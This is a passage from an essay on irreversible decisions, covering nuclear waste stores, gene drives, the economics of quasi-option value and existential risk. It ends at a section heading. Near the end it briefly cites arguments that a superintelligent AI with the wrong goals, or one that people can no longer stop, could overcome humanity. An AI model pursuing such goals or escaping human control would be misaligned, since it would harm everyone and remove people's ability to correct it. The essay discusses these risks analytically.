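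A century of access also protects against some errors much better than others. If tunnels deform or water comes in, workers may notice within years. But engineers design the containers for the most dangerous waste to last for centuries, so if they have overestimated how well the clay will hold radioactive material, the evidence may appear long after the 100 years are over. The recognition lag would then be longer than the correction window, and better lifting equipment would not change that.

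Faults can appear early, as they did at Asse, an old salt mine in Germany. Between 1967 and 1978 its operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste there, with no plan to take them out. Water has been leaking in since at least 1988. In 2013 the German parliament ordered the waste removed, but the operator does not expect to start before the 2030s. A design that allowed for retrieval would probably have made the removal cheaper and quicker.

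### Gene drives and the price of control

A gene drive is a piece of genetic material that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. Researchers hope to use them to reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread malaria, or to make the mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so delay also causes irreversible harm.

A self-sustaining drive can spread from a small release because its advantage repeats in every generation. In an idealised case where carriers pass the drive on to all their offspring and the population mates at random, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared each generation. If that share starts at 99%, it falls to about 98%, then 96%. The drive's share grows from 1% to about 72% after seven generations and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%.

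Real drives work less well, because some animals develop resistance or the drive weakens its carriers. But the calculation shows why a few escaped animals could matter. If they reach a neighbouring population or breed with a related species, the drive can start spreading there too. Stopping further releases would not stop it. In Collingridge's terms, monitoring would have to cover every place the animals could reach, and nobody has shown how to correct a mistake in the wild.

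Researchers have therefore proposed gene drives that limit themselves. In one type, the part that powers the drive is inherited in the ordinary way, so the effect fades if that part puts its carriers at a disadvantage. Another type spreads only if carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. If a few carriers strayed into a neighbouring population, the drive would die out there. In principle, people could also reverse the change by releasing enough unmodified animals.

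This control makes the safest design harder to use over large areas. If the threshold is one half, changing an isolated population of 10,000 mosquitoes takes a release of more than 10,000 carriers, whereas a self-sustaining drive might start from 100. Releases that large may be practical on an island or in a city, but much less so across rural Africa, where most malaria deaths occur.

By the end of 2025, nobody had released a gene drive animal into the wild. In August 2025, Target Malaria, a research consortium, released genetically modified male mosquitoes without a drive in a village in Burkina Faso. Less than two weeks later, the government ordered it to stop all its work in the country. In late 2025, researchers in a secure laboratory in Tanzania reported that modified mosquitoes designed to be compatible with a drive had blocked malaria parasites taken from local patients.

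International bodies have asked for caution without banning the technology. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on protecting species, agreed that governments should assess each release separately and seek the consent of communities it might affect. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, adopted a policy of judging such uses of biotechnology case by case and narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically modified wild species. The convention's members were due to meet again in Yerevan in October 2026.

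### Reversible in practice or only on paper

France has already had one underground store that officials described as reversible. From 1999 the operators of StocaMine, in a former potash mine in Alsace, put about 44,000 tonnes of toxic industrial waste underground, promising they could take it out again. A fire in 2002 ended the deliveries. The salt slowly closed in around the galleries, and officials argued for years over the cost and danger of removal. Workers eventually brought out some 2,000 tonnes, including most of the mercury waste, and the state decided to seal in the rest despite local opposition.

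The promise of reversibility failed even though the containers could physically have been removed when the store opened. Removal became more dangerous as the mine deformed, and nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for it in time. Such a promise is more believable if the operator has removed real containers under realistic conditions, has set aside the money, and must act by a date well before the ground closes in. Someone other than the operator also needs the power to order the removal.

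Engineers can use Cigéo's pilot phase to test the machines for retrieving waste, but not to find out whether a parliament 80 years from now will pay to use them, though a protected fund would make that more likely. For gene drives, even the technical test is difficult. Some researchers have proposed a second drive that would spread through the population and overwrite the first. It would leave some of its own modified genes behind and could not restore a species that had already died out. Experiments on caged insects can show whether the overwriting works in principle, but researchers could not find out whether it reaches every wild population without first releasing the drive they might need to undo.

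## How much is it worth to wait before an irreversible step?

Croy objected that nobody can say whether flexibility is worth what is given up for it without knowing the probabilities. Economists have worked out how to make that comparison for people willing to estimate them. In 1974, papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry showed that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits can lead planners to take irreversible steps too early, because it leaves out what they would have learned by waiting. Economists call the resulting case for waiting the irreversibility effect.

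Suppose a government can build a chemical plant now or one period later, and can never remove it. If it builds now, the plant earns $10 million in the first period. In the second it earns 30 if its process turns out to be harmless and loses 40 if it is harmful, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth

10 + (½ × 30) − (½ × 40) = 5.

A planner who stops there will build, since 5 is better than nothing. But suppose scientists will find out whether the process is harmful before the second period begins. A government that waits earns nothing at first, then builds only if the process is harmless:

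(½ × 30) + (½ × 0) = 15.

Waiting gives up 10 but avoids an even chance of losing 40, which is worth 20.

### The model behind the example

Michael Hanemann later rewrote the 1974 model in clearer notation. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies this version to a planner deciding how much of a piece of wild land to develop.

- d₁ and d₂ are the shares of the land that the planner develops in the first and second periods. Development is permanent.
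- B₁(d₁) is the benefit in the first period, which the planner knows.
- θ is what the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant growing there will prove useful.
- B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the benefit in the second period. It depends on the total area developed and on θ.
- E[ ] is an expected value, the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.
- V∗(d₁) is the expected benefit over both periods if the planner learns nothing before choosing d₂. V̂(d₁) is the same total if she learns θ first.

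If she develops nothing in the first period, the two totals are

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

In the first line she picks the option with the better average. In the second she picks the better option for each value of θ, then averages the results. For the chemical plant, V∗(0) is 0, the larger of 0 and −5, while V̂(0) is 15.

V̂(0) can never be smaller than V∗(0), because a planner who knows θ can always make the choice she would have made without knowing it. If she develops everything at once, learning makes no difference:

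V∗(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

If a planner builds now and can't undo it, what she learns later comes too late to use. The chance to learn therefore adds value only to waiting, and a planner who ignores it undervalues waiting.

Even someone willing to bet 40 on a coin toss should wait before building this plant, because the figures are all plain averages, with no adjustment for a dislike of risk.

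The quasi-option value is the difference V̂(0) − V∗(0), which is 15 in the example. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe it as the subsidy that would correct a planner who ignores learning. She values building at 5 and waiting at 0, so a subsidy of 15 for waiting would lead her to the right choice. Sunstein's legal principle for irreversible harm, discussed in a later section, builds on the same idea.

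Quasi-option value differs slightly from the value of information. The prospect of learning raises the value of the planner's best choice from 5 to 15, so the information is worth 10 to her. The quasi-option value is larger because it compares the value of waiting with and without learning, even though she would not wait if she could not learn. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call it a conditional value of information.

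Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the calculation with a wild relative of maize that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary maize, it grows back every year, so crossing the two successfully could spare farmers the cost of replanting. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring a benefit, of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would pay. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so developing now would make sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. The probabilities are invented, and the botanists had already made their discovery, but the example shows that a fairly unlikely benefit can justify some delay.

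### Learning in time

A government that waits may still not learn the truth about the chemical plant before the second period. Let q be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, building then would be worth −5 on average, so the government does not build and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 15q, which exceeds 5 only if q is greater than one third.

Impatience raises this threshold. If the government values second-period money 10% less than first-period money, building now is worth 5.5 and waiting is worth 13.5q, where q is the chance of learning in time. Waiting is then the better choice only if q is above about 41%.

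What people do while they wait can matter more than how long they wait. Delaying the sale of leaded petrol in 1926 would have taught Americans little about small doses if the Public Health Service had still failed to do the research its committee had requested. Mesothelioma appears so slowly that watching patients for five years would give a q close to zero. The biologists who wanted a ten-year survey before the sea-level canal was built had a much stronger case. Their survey would hardly have delayed construction, so even a modest chance of learning something decisive could have justified its cost.

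The answer must also be able to change the decision. In the example, a plant that starts in the second period is worth building only if the probability of harm is below 3/7, or about 43%. If research could move the estimate only from 50% to 45% or 55%, the government would refuse to build in the second period whatever the result. Waiting for that research would be worth nothing, even though scientists would learn from it.

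### When only building reveals the harm

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that the planner learns the same amount whether or not she builds. Fisher and Krutilla defend this assumption for wild species, because biologists learn about a plant's medical uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) gives a case where the assumption fails. A company that drills for oil in a wilderness learns how much oil is there, and there may be no other way to find out.

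Suppose that only a working plant can show whether the chemical process is harmful. The government then learns nothing by waiting, so q is zero and waiting is worth nothing. Building is still worth 5, so the government should build now, even though it has an even chance of losing 30 overall. Fisher and Krutilla cite Miller and Lad, who showed that some irreversible development can be the best choice because of the information it brings, even if it turns out to be a mistake. They also cite Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who found that development can be worthwhile just to learn whether it is irreversible.

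The government could also run a reversible pilot, a small plant that operates in the first period at a cost of 3, shows whether the process is harmless, and can then be removed. The government builds the full plant only if the process is harmless, so the pilot is worth 15 − 3 = 12, compared with 5 for building at once. The pilot is the better choice as long as it costs less than 10.

An unreliable pilot is worth less. If it gives a clear answer with probability r, and the government builds nothing without a clear answer, the pilot's value is 15r − 3. This is better than building immediately only if r is above 8/15, or about 53%. A pilot may also do some permanent damage. If a harmful process leaves damage of 4 at the pilot site, the expected value of a reliable pilot falls from 12 to 10.

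A pilot is also useful only if the harm would show up in it. Engineers learned little about wet slopes in Panama from craters in the Nevada desert. A pilot can end too soon to show the harm. Fisher and Krutilla point out that most of the CFCs in a refrigerator escape after its owner has scrapped it, and that the skin cancers from a thinner ozone layer come later still. A trial of a few hundred refrigerators over five years would have found nothing wrong. If the harm could be too large to survive, there may be nobody left to apply what the pilot showed.

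### The investor's option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) develops a related idea about business investment. In one example, a firm can spend a fixed sum on a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. It cannot recover the money once it has invested. The firm is like the holder of a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing.

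Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this option value and the quasi-option value are formally equivalent. He put the benefits from the land model into Dixit and Pindyck's formula, then took the best result with learning and subtracted the best result without it. Cancelling the matching terms left V̂(0) − V∗(0).

The chemical plant shows why that last step does not always work. With learning, the best choice is to wait, which is worth 15. Without learning, the best choice is to build now, which is worth 5. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is therefore 10, but the quasi-option value is 15. Fisher's terms cancel only if the planner would wait both with and without learning. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate pointed out this error and split Dixit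 and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing without learning anything. For the plant, postponing without learning is worth −5, so the two parts add up to 15 − 5 = 10.

In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) argued that the two values differ if a planner who ignores learning would build at once, which Fisher had missed, but can be equal if she would not, which Mensink and Requate had missed. The table shows both cases, with amounts in millions of dollars. Only the plant's first-period return changes from row to row.

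| First-period return | Worth of building now | Worth of waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Wait |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | Wait |
| 18 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 2 | Wait |
| 25 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 | Build now |

The distinction matters because each value needs its own decision rule. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that a planner should build now only if the project's ordinary net value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of building later without new information. In this example, building later without new information is worth zero. With Dixit and Pindyck's value, she should postpone whenever it is above zero. Mixing up the rules can lead to the wrong choice. In the third row, building now is worth 13 and Dixit and Pindyck's value is 2, so a planner who compared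 the two would build, although waiting is worth 15.

Even official guidance uses the terms inconsistently. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the extra value of waiting compared with the better of two alternatives, building now or preserving for ever. Here that gives 10 instead of 15. The chapter cites Traeger's proof that the two concepts differ, yet its conclusion treats them as the same.

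The chapter also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's accounts as if it were a separate benefit, like timber or clean water. Quasi-option value measures how much a planner gains by making the decision properly. If she has already compared building now with waiting and learning, her comparison already includes that gain.

There is little evidence on how large this gain is in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for committing now instead of learning for another year, equal to more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water. That survey was small and measured stated preferences,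 so it is weak evidence of what waiting would have been worth for a canal or a chemical.

### Partial steps and Epstein's condition

So far the choice has been between developing all of the land and developing none of it. Arrow and Fisher assumed that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so if developing any of the land is worthwhile, developing all of it is best. Hanemann showed that if a planner can choose any amount in between, the prospect of learning does not always mean that she should develop less. Fisher and Krutilla restored Arrow and Fisher's result by dividing the land into plots, each with its own benefits in proportion to the area developed. The planner then decides plot by plot, and develops fewer plots if she expects to learn. But the result holds only if developing one plot does not affect the value of another, which they admitted is less plausible. A road through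 one part of a forest, for example, may drive animals out of the rest.

In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a more general condition. Let x be the size of the step today, and π the probability of harm that the planner will believe in once the news has arrived. Let J(x, π) be the best expected value she can get from then on. What matters is the slope ∂J/∂x, the change in that future value if she takes a slightly larger step today. Under some technical assumptions:

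- If the slope is concave in π (its graph bends downwards), better information calls for a smaller step today.
- If the slope is convex in π (its graph bends upwards), better information calls for a larger step.
- If it is neither, there is no general answer.

The decision to build the chemical plant is all or nothing, but it shows how the first case works. Having built the plant costs the government nothing in the second period if it would want to build then anyway; otherwise, it bears the loss. Without news, the probability of harm stays at one half and the expected cost of having built is 5. If the government will learn for certain whether the plant is harmful, the cost is equally likely to be 0 or 40, which averages 20. The prospect of learning therefore raises the expected cost of having built from 5 to 20, and the first-period return must exceed 20 to justify building at once.

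Graham-Tomasi calls this kind of charge a "quasi-option tax". Using Epstein's approach, he shows that better information reduces development even when the planner can develop any share of the land. He assumes that each extra hectare adds less benefit than the last and that development does not itself produce the information. In *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007) re-examine which conditions are necessary for the effect and which are sufficient.

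Pollution that builds up can give the opposite result. Suppose a factory earns 10x − x²/2 from emitting x tonnes in the first period and 10y − y²/2 from emitting y tonnes in the second. The pollutant never breaks down, and the owner must pay for the total damage, θ(x + y)²/2, where θ is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. If she won't learn θ before the second period, her best plan is to emit about 3.3 tonnes in each period. If she will, she should emit 5 tonnes in the first, then 10 if the pollutant is harmless and none if it is harmful.

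The prospect of learning raises her best first-period emissions by half, even though the pollution is permanent. She can emit more at first because she can make up for it later by emitting less. If the pollutant is harmful, the total is 5 tonnes instead of 6.7.

Irreversibility still has some effect if the possible damage is worse. If θ is either 0 or 8, the owner may later wish she could remove pollution. Because she can't, she does best with learning to emit 2 tonnes in the first period, instead of the 3.8 she would choose if she could remove pollution at the cost the formula implies. But without learning she would emit only 1.1 tonnes, so the prospect of learning still justifies less caution at the start.

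In 1997, Alistair and David Ulph examined whether irreversibility justifies lower emissions today in the case of global warming. According to Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, they found that the answer depends on technical assumptions about the planner's preferences and about how learning reduces uncertainty. Expecting to learn more is therefore not enough to justify caution. We also need to know whether people could make up for today's step later, and at what cost.

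### Money sunk in precautions

Precautions can be irreversible too, as Sunstein noted. Charles Kolstad (1996) distinguished between the lasting damage done by a pollutant that builds up and the money sunk into preventing it. A power company that replaces a coal plant with a gas plant to cut emissions cannot get its money back if the emissions turn out to matter less than it feared.

Suppose a factory can fit a filter for 12, and the cost is the same now or later. If its smoke is harmful, which has a probability of one half, an unfiltered chimney does permanent damage of 8 in the first period and 18 in the second. A planner who ignores learning compares 12 for fitting the filter now with an expected 13 for leaving the chimney alone, and fits it. If she will learn the truth before the second period, she can wait and fit the filter only if she needs it. Her expected cost is

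(½ × 8) + (½ × 12) = 10.

Here, ignoring learning makes her too cautious.

In general, let p be the probability of harm, D the damage done during the delay if the smoke is harmful, and K the cost of the filter. If the truth is sure to arrive in time and the filter would then be worth fitting, waiting is cheaper when

p × D < (1 − p) × K.

The left side is the expected damage from acting late, and the right side is the expected saving from not buying an unnecessary filter. With even odds and a filter that costs 12, the planner should wait only if a period's delay would do less than 12 in damage. If it would do 16, the expected cost of waiting is 14, so she should fit the filter at once for 12.

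This explains why both sides of the climate policy debate can appeal to the value of waiting. One side wants to put off spending until scientists know more, and the other wants to keep the climate as it is. The OECD points out that warming and its damage increase while governments wait, so the added damage should be weighed against the money saved.

Greater uncertainty can favor either waiting or acting. Pindyck studied a planner who is unsure how costly pollution will be to society and found that greater uncertainty is a reason to delay spending on emission cuts. Saphores and Carr studied a planner who is unsure how much of the pollutant will build up. She can cut emissions once, at a cost she cannot recover, and has to choose when. With a little uncertainty, they found no simple rule, because the unrecoverable cost is a reason to wait and the irreversible pollution is a reason to act. With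 enough uncertainty, she should cut emissions immediately. In their model, damage rises faster than the amount of pollution, so an unexpectedly large build-up adds more damage than an equally large shortfall prevents.

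## When does learning by trial and error fail?

Quasi-option value is a reason to wait and learn first, but people also learn by acting and then correcting their mistakes. Much progress in engineering, medicine and government has come this way. The philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a strong case for this method. Both distrusted planners who thought they could foresee everything that might go wrong.

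### The case for small mistakes

In a 1940 lecture, reproduced in the technology blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022), Popper contrasted "Utopian" reformers, who want to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" reformers, who look for the worst existing evils and change one institution at a time to reduce them. If a new health insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and officials can adjust the scheme fairly easily. Because they have changed only one thing, they can also see what the change did. Rebuilding everything at once upsets so many people that the rulers have to ignore complaints, and they end up suppressing the reasonable ones too. Powerful interests also come to depend on the plan's success.

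Popper argued that even a small experiment such as a new tax is informative, because it takes place in a real society under normal conditions. He was answering a Utopian who might object that small experiments show little about how a large change would work. He accepted that engineers can plan an entire factory in advance, but only because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines and factories. The designers of the nuclear canal through Panama were Utopians by this test, since nobody had ever fired a long row of very large charges in wet ground.

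Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian social engineering is hard to maintain, because the scientific method he relied on can help people choose means but not ends. With technology, a small step can also become a large one when it is repeated. Selling one refrigerator that contains CFCs is a small step, but companies sold millions before anyone knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

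In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky attacked "trial without error", the demand that people solve a technology's problems before introducing it. Often people can find those problems only by using the technology, so the rule forbids the trials that would reveal them. People then lose the technology's benefits, never learn how to make it safer, and go on living with any dangers it would have removed. If they also believe that no dose of a chemical is safe, they will treat even the smallest conceivable harm as a reason to stop.

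Wildavsky also warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about, according to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought. Something similar happened when CFCs replaced refrigerants known to be poisonous, although no ban was involved. Wildavsky added that a government that requires everyone to follow the safest known practice stops them from finding a safer one.

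Aaron Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear, to anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent them. Suppose a town can afford either a vaccine that would prevent 90% of the deaths from one particular disease, or a hospital that would prevent 30% of the deaths from any disease. If the chance that the next epidemic is that particular disease is p, the vaccine would prevent an expected 90% × p of the deaths, so it is the better choice only if p is above one third. When people are bad at predicting the next danger, general resilience protects them better.

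A hospital is useful in an epidemic only if enough doctors survive to run it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". But in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

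### What the method needs

Trial and error works only if people can survive their errors, notice them soon, trace them to their cause and change course. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States handled five kinds of technological hazard. They expected trial and error to fail with toxic chemicals, but were surprised by how much farmers and regulators had learned from their mistakes with pesticides.

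In the 1870s beekeepers began to notice that orchard sprays were killing their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers not to spray until the trees had finished flowering. Orchardists quickly agreed, because they needed the bees to pollinate their crops.

Farmers were slower to deal with arsenic on fruit. In 1919 health officials in Boston began seizing apples and pears, some of which carried more than 20 times the residue accepted in world trade. The federal government spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. In 1925 a family in Britain fell ill from arsenic on American apples. British newspapers published nearly a thousand articles, cartoons and editorials, and the British government threatened an embargo. Growers had known about the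 problem for years, but American shippers limited the arsenic on exported fruit only when they risked losing those sales. The fruit that Americans ate improved more gradually.

Morone and Woodhouse conclude that long delays slowed this learning but did not prevent it. That is fair for residues on food, which had fallen considerably by the 1980s, but less so for the soil. By the 1920s, some orchard soils contained more than 40 times the natural level of arsenic, and arsenic from old sprays was still damaging rice in parts of the Mississippi Valley when their book came out.

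In social policy, it is often hard to tell what caused a result. If a police department puts more officers in the subway and crime falls, the reason may be the economy or even the weather. A department that credits its own tactics may repeat them elsewhere without success. The table compares these cases with some earlier ones.

| Case | Can people survive the error? | Do they notice it soon? | Can they trace the cause? | Do they change course? |
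|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard sprays and bees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos | Many of those exposed cannot | No | Easily for mesothelioma, less so for lung cancer | After decades |
| Leaded petrol | Mostly, but with lasting harm to children | No | Not without an unexposed group | After decades |
| StocaMine waste store | Yes | Yes, after the 2002 fire | Yes | Barely |
| New police tactics | Yes | Usually | Often not | Sometimes in the wrong direction |
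| Worldwide engineered epidemic | Perhaps not | Perhaps too late | Perhaps | Only if enough people survive |

### Making errors survivable

Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators could sometimes make errors survivable first and then learn from them, rather than forbid a trial or wait for a disaster. Their best example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that it would create new epidemic diseases.

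The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American agency for medical research, prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers had to work behind physical barriers and use organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists then tested worst-case scenarios, concentrating on the bacterium that most experiments used. As the results came in and experience grew, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

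Morone and Woodhouse turned this into a general procedure. Regulators should first guard against the worst outcome and err on the side of caution. They should then reduce the most important uncertainties by testing and by monitoring actual use, and tighten or loosen the precautions as they learn. Some critics thought the NIH had relaxed its rules too soon, but under this procedure it could also have tightened them again.

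Nuclear power was harder to handle this way. Early American reactors had containment buildings designed for the worst accident that engineers considered credible. By the later 1960s, reactors had grown so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold. Regulators therefore concentrated on keeping errors from causing a meltdown, using wide safety margins and backup systems. They could test parts of a reactor, but melting down a whole reactor would have taught them little, because a meltdown can take many courses and each test would show only one.

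The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed mistakes in design, maintenance, management and operation. It gave people living within 50 miles an average radiation dose of less than 1% of what they receive each year from natural background sources. Regulators then changed the rules on operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures. Wildavsky could reasonably count this as a success for resilience, but the dose was so low because of precautions taken in anticipation of an accident.

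Morone and Woodhouse suggest other remedies when results come too slowly or are hard to interpret. People can try several options at once, as the wartime atomic bomb project did with methods of enriching uranium. They can run a pilot programme in which fewer outside influences confuse the result. Airline crews practise emergencies in simulators, where a crash kills no one. Simultaneous trials save time in choosing between options, but they do not make a slow harm appear sooner. If people had tested ten kinds of asbestos at once, the cancers would still have taken decades to appear.

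The book is more confident about the American record than later events justify. It says that damage to the ozone layer might be somewhat less than scientists first expected, although a British team had announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In the review *And Grappling With Its Risks*, Lowrance recalls that the book first appeared in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that a few decades without a catastrophe in one country could be partly luck.

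### Catastrophes that allow no second attempt

Learning by trial and error depends on someone being left to make the next adjustment. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He argues that people learned to manage epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents because these happened many times and left survivors who could change their habits and institutions. An existential catastrophe, he writes, leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors".

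To avoid an irreversible disaster, governments would have to foresee it and pay to prevent it before anything like it had happened. Bostrom expects them to do too little. People find it hard to take an unprecedented disaster seriously, and because prevention protects everyone, each country can leave others to pay for it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He argues that because humanity could not recover from even one, it has to manage these risks without the trial and error it relies on elsewhere.

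Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine whose makers give it the wrong goals, and an engineered virus that kills most people it infects but takes a long time to cause symptoms. Trial and error would fail against such a virus because it could spread around the world before anyone noticed it and leave too few people to respond.

Humanity's long survival is weak evidence that it will survive the new threats it is creating, because, as Bostrom writes in a later paper, *Existential Risk*, people have "no track record of surviving" them. Even a clean record would prove little at first. Suppose each experiment of some kind has a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving 50 of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The researchers would then have a perfect safety record, but the next experiment would be exactly as dangerous as the first. If each experiment instead had a 1% chance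 of destroying one laboratory, an accident would probably reveal the danger within the first 70, and the other laboratories could change their methods.

### Errors that survivors cannot correct

People could also survive an existential catastrophe but be unable to recover. Bostrom counts as such catastrophes futures in which humans live on but can never develop further, and others in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything people now value. Lock-in is the general term for a state in which values or institutions become so secure that nobody can change them, even if people see the error and know its cause.

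Lock-in goes further than the entrenchment Collingridge described. Replacing leaded petrol was slow and expensive, but governments managed it. Past dictatorships have also ended. Popper thought a Utopian plan would probably take longer than its founder's lifetime to carry out, and that the successors might no longer share the founder's ideals. He considered this a weakness of such plans, but it is also one way societies escape from bad ones. A world government that could identify every dissident and had no foreign rivals might prevent that escape. Nobody has shown that any technology could make a regime so stable, and the idea could not be tested safely.

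In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when an action could threaten humanity's existence or its essential character, people should give more weight to the forecast of doom than to the forecast of bliss. Without claiming that gloomy forecasts are more often right, he pointed out that evolution works in small steps and can survive many errors, whereas modern technology takes large steps quickly, and each step tends to force the next. He also held that although individuals may gamble with what belongs to them, nobody has the right to risk the whole of humanity for an improvement it could live without.

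Jonas's rule is easiest to apply when only one option could end in disaster. Bostrom gives an example in which both options could. Medicine based on microscopic machines might one day end the danger from biological weapons, but someone could also turn the machines into weapons. A government that followed the worse forecast would have reason to fear both developing the machines and doing without them.

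### What the critics reply

Nobody can learn from extinction, but people may learn a great deal from smaller failures beforehand. In one case Bostrom describes, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but the accident suggested that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier. The researchers published their work openly, so it could help an attacker as well as someone designing a defence.

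A near miss or a safe, smaller trial helps predict a larger event only if both would work in the same way. The light fallout from an earlier test, for example, misled the planners of Castle Bravo.

Whether this condition holds is central to the dispute over advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers must succeed with the first AI powerful enough to overcome humanity, because safety methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on one that people can no longer stop. Responding to an earlier version of this argument in 2022, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he expected developers to learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand.

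Other critics think the focus on total catastrophe is a mistake. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom's definition leaves out disasters that would cause mass suffering but not end humanity. Bostrom had already acknowledged that a disaster humanity could recover from may still be terrible. If the institute's essay is right about the odds, Wildavsky's resilience becomes more valuable, because survivors would need food, medicine and working institutions whatever the disaster was.

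Excessive caution could also make a bad state permanent. The same essay criticizes Bostrom for treating risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. That is truer of his emphasis than of his definition, which counts a permanent failure to develop as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a worldwide ban that nobody could ever lift might also be one.

Enforcing such a ban would take a very powerful authority. Bostrom says that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. But Popper's argument about dictators would apply to this authority. Its officials would have to ignore many complaints to do their job, and they might ignore the ones showing that they had banned the wrong thing. A ban that expires unless governments renew it would be easier to correct, but would give less protection if the danger were real.

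The last objection is that tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. If a billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, 10¹⁶ people would be born. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save an expected 10,000 lives. A project's supporters could use this arithmetic to argue for taking money from a hospital if they could imagine a remote way the project might prevent extinction. If its opponents imagined an equally remote way it might cause extinction, neither side could show that the other was wrong, because nobody can measure probabilities that small.

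Ord's case does not depend on such small numbers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. If these figures are even roughly right, the objection fails, because people routinely pay to reduce much smaller risks. But they are personal judgements, which can look strange to other people. In 2002, Bostrom ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, and he placed the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off above both superintelligence and engineered viruses. British customers and inspectors could test American apples and correct the growers' ideas about arsenic, but no one can test Bostrom's list in a similar way.

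## What rules could force the question before the act?

Someone has to ask about an irreversible mistake before it happens, but the people running a project often have no reason to. In August 1966 biologists from the Smithsonian Institution met officials planning the sea-level canal to discuss a survey of marine life. Harry Woodbury of the Army Corps of Engineers warned the biologists against words like "catastrophe". He explained that his superiors' task was to decide where to build the canal, not whether to. Keiner describes the meeting in *Assessing Mankind's Most Gigantic Biological Experiment*, a chapter of *Deep Cut*.

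### Rubinoff's commission and Kennedy's order

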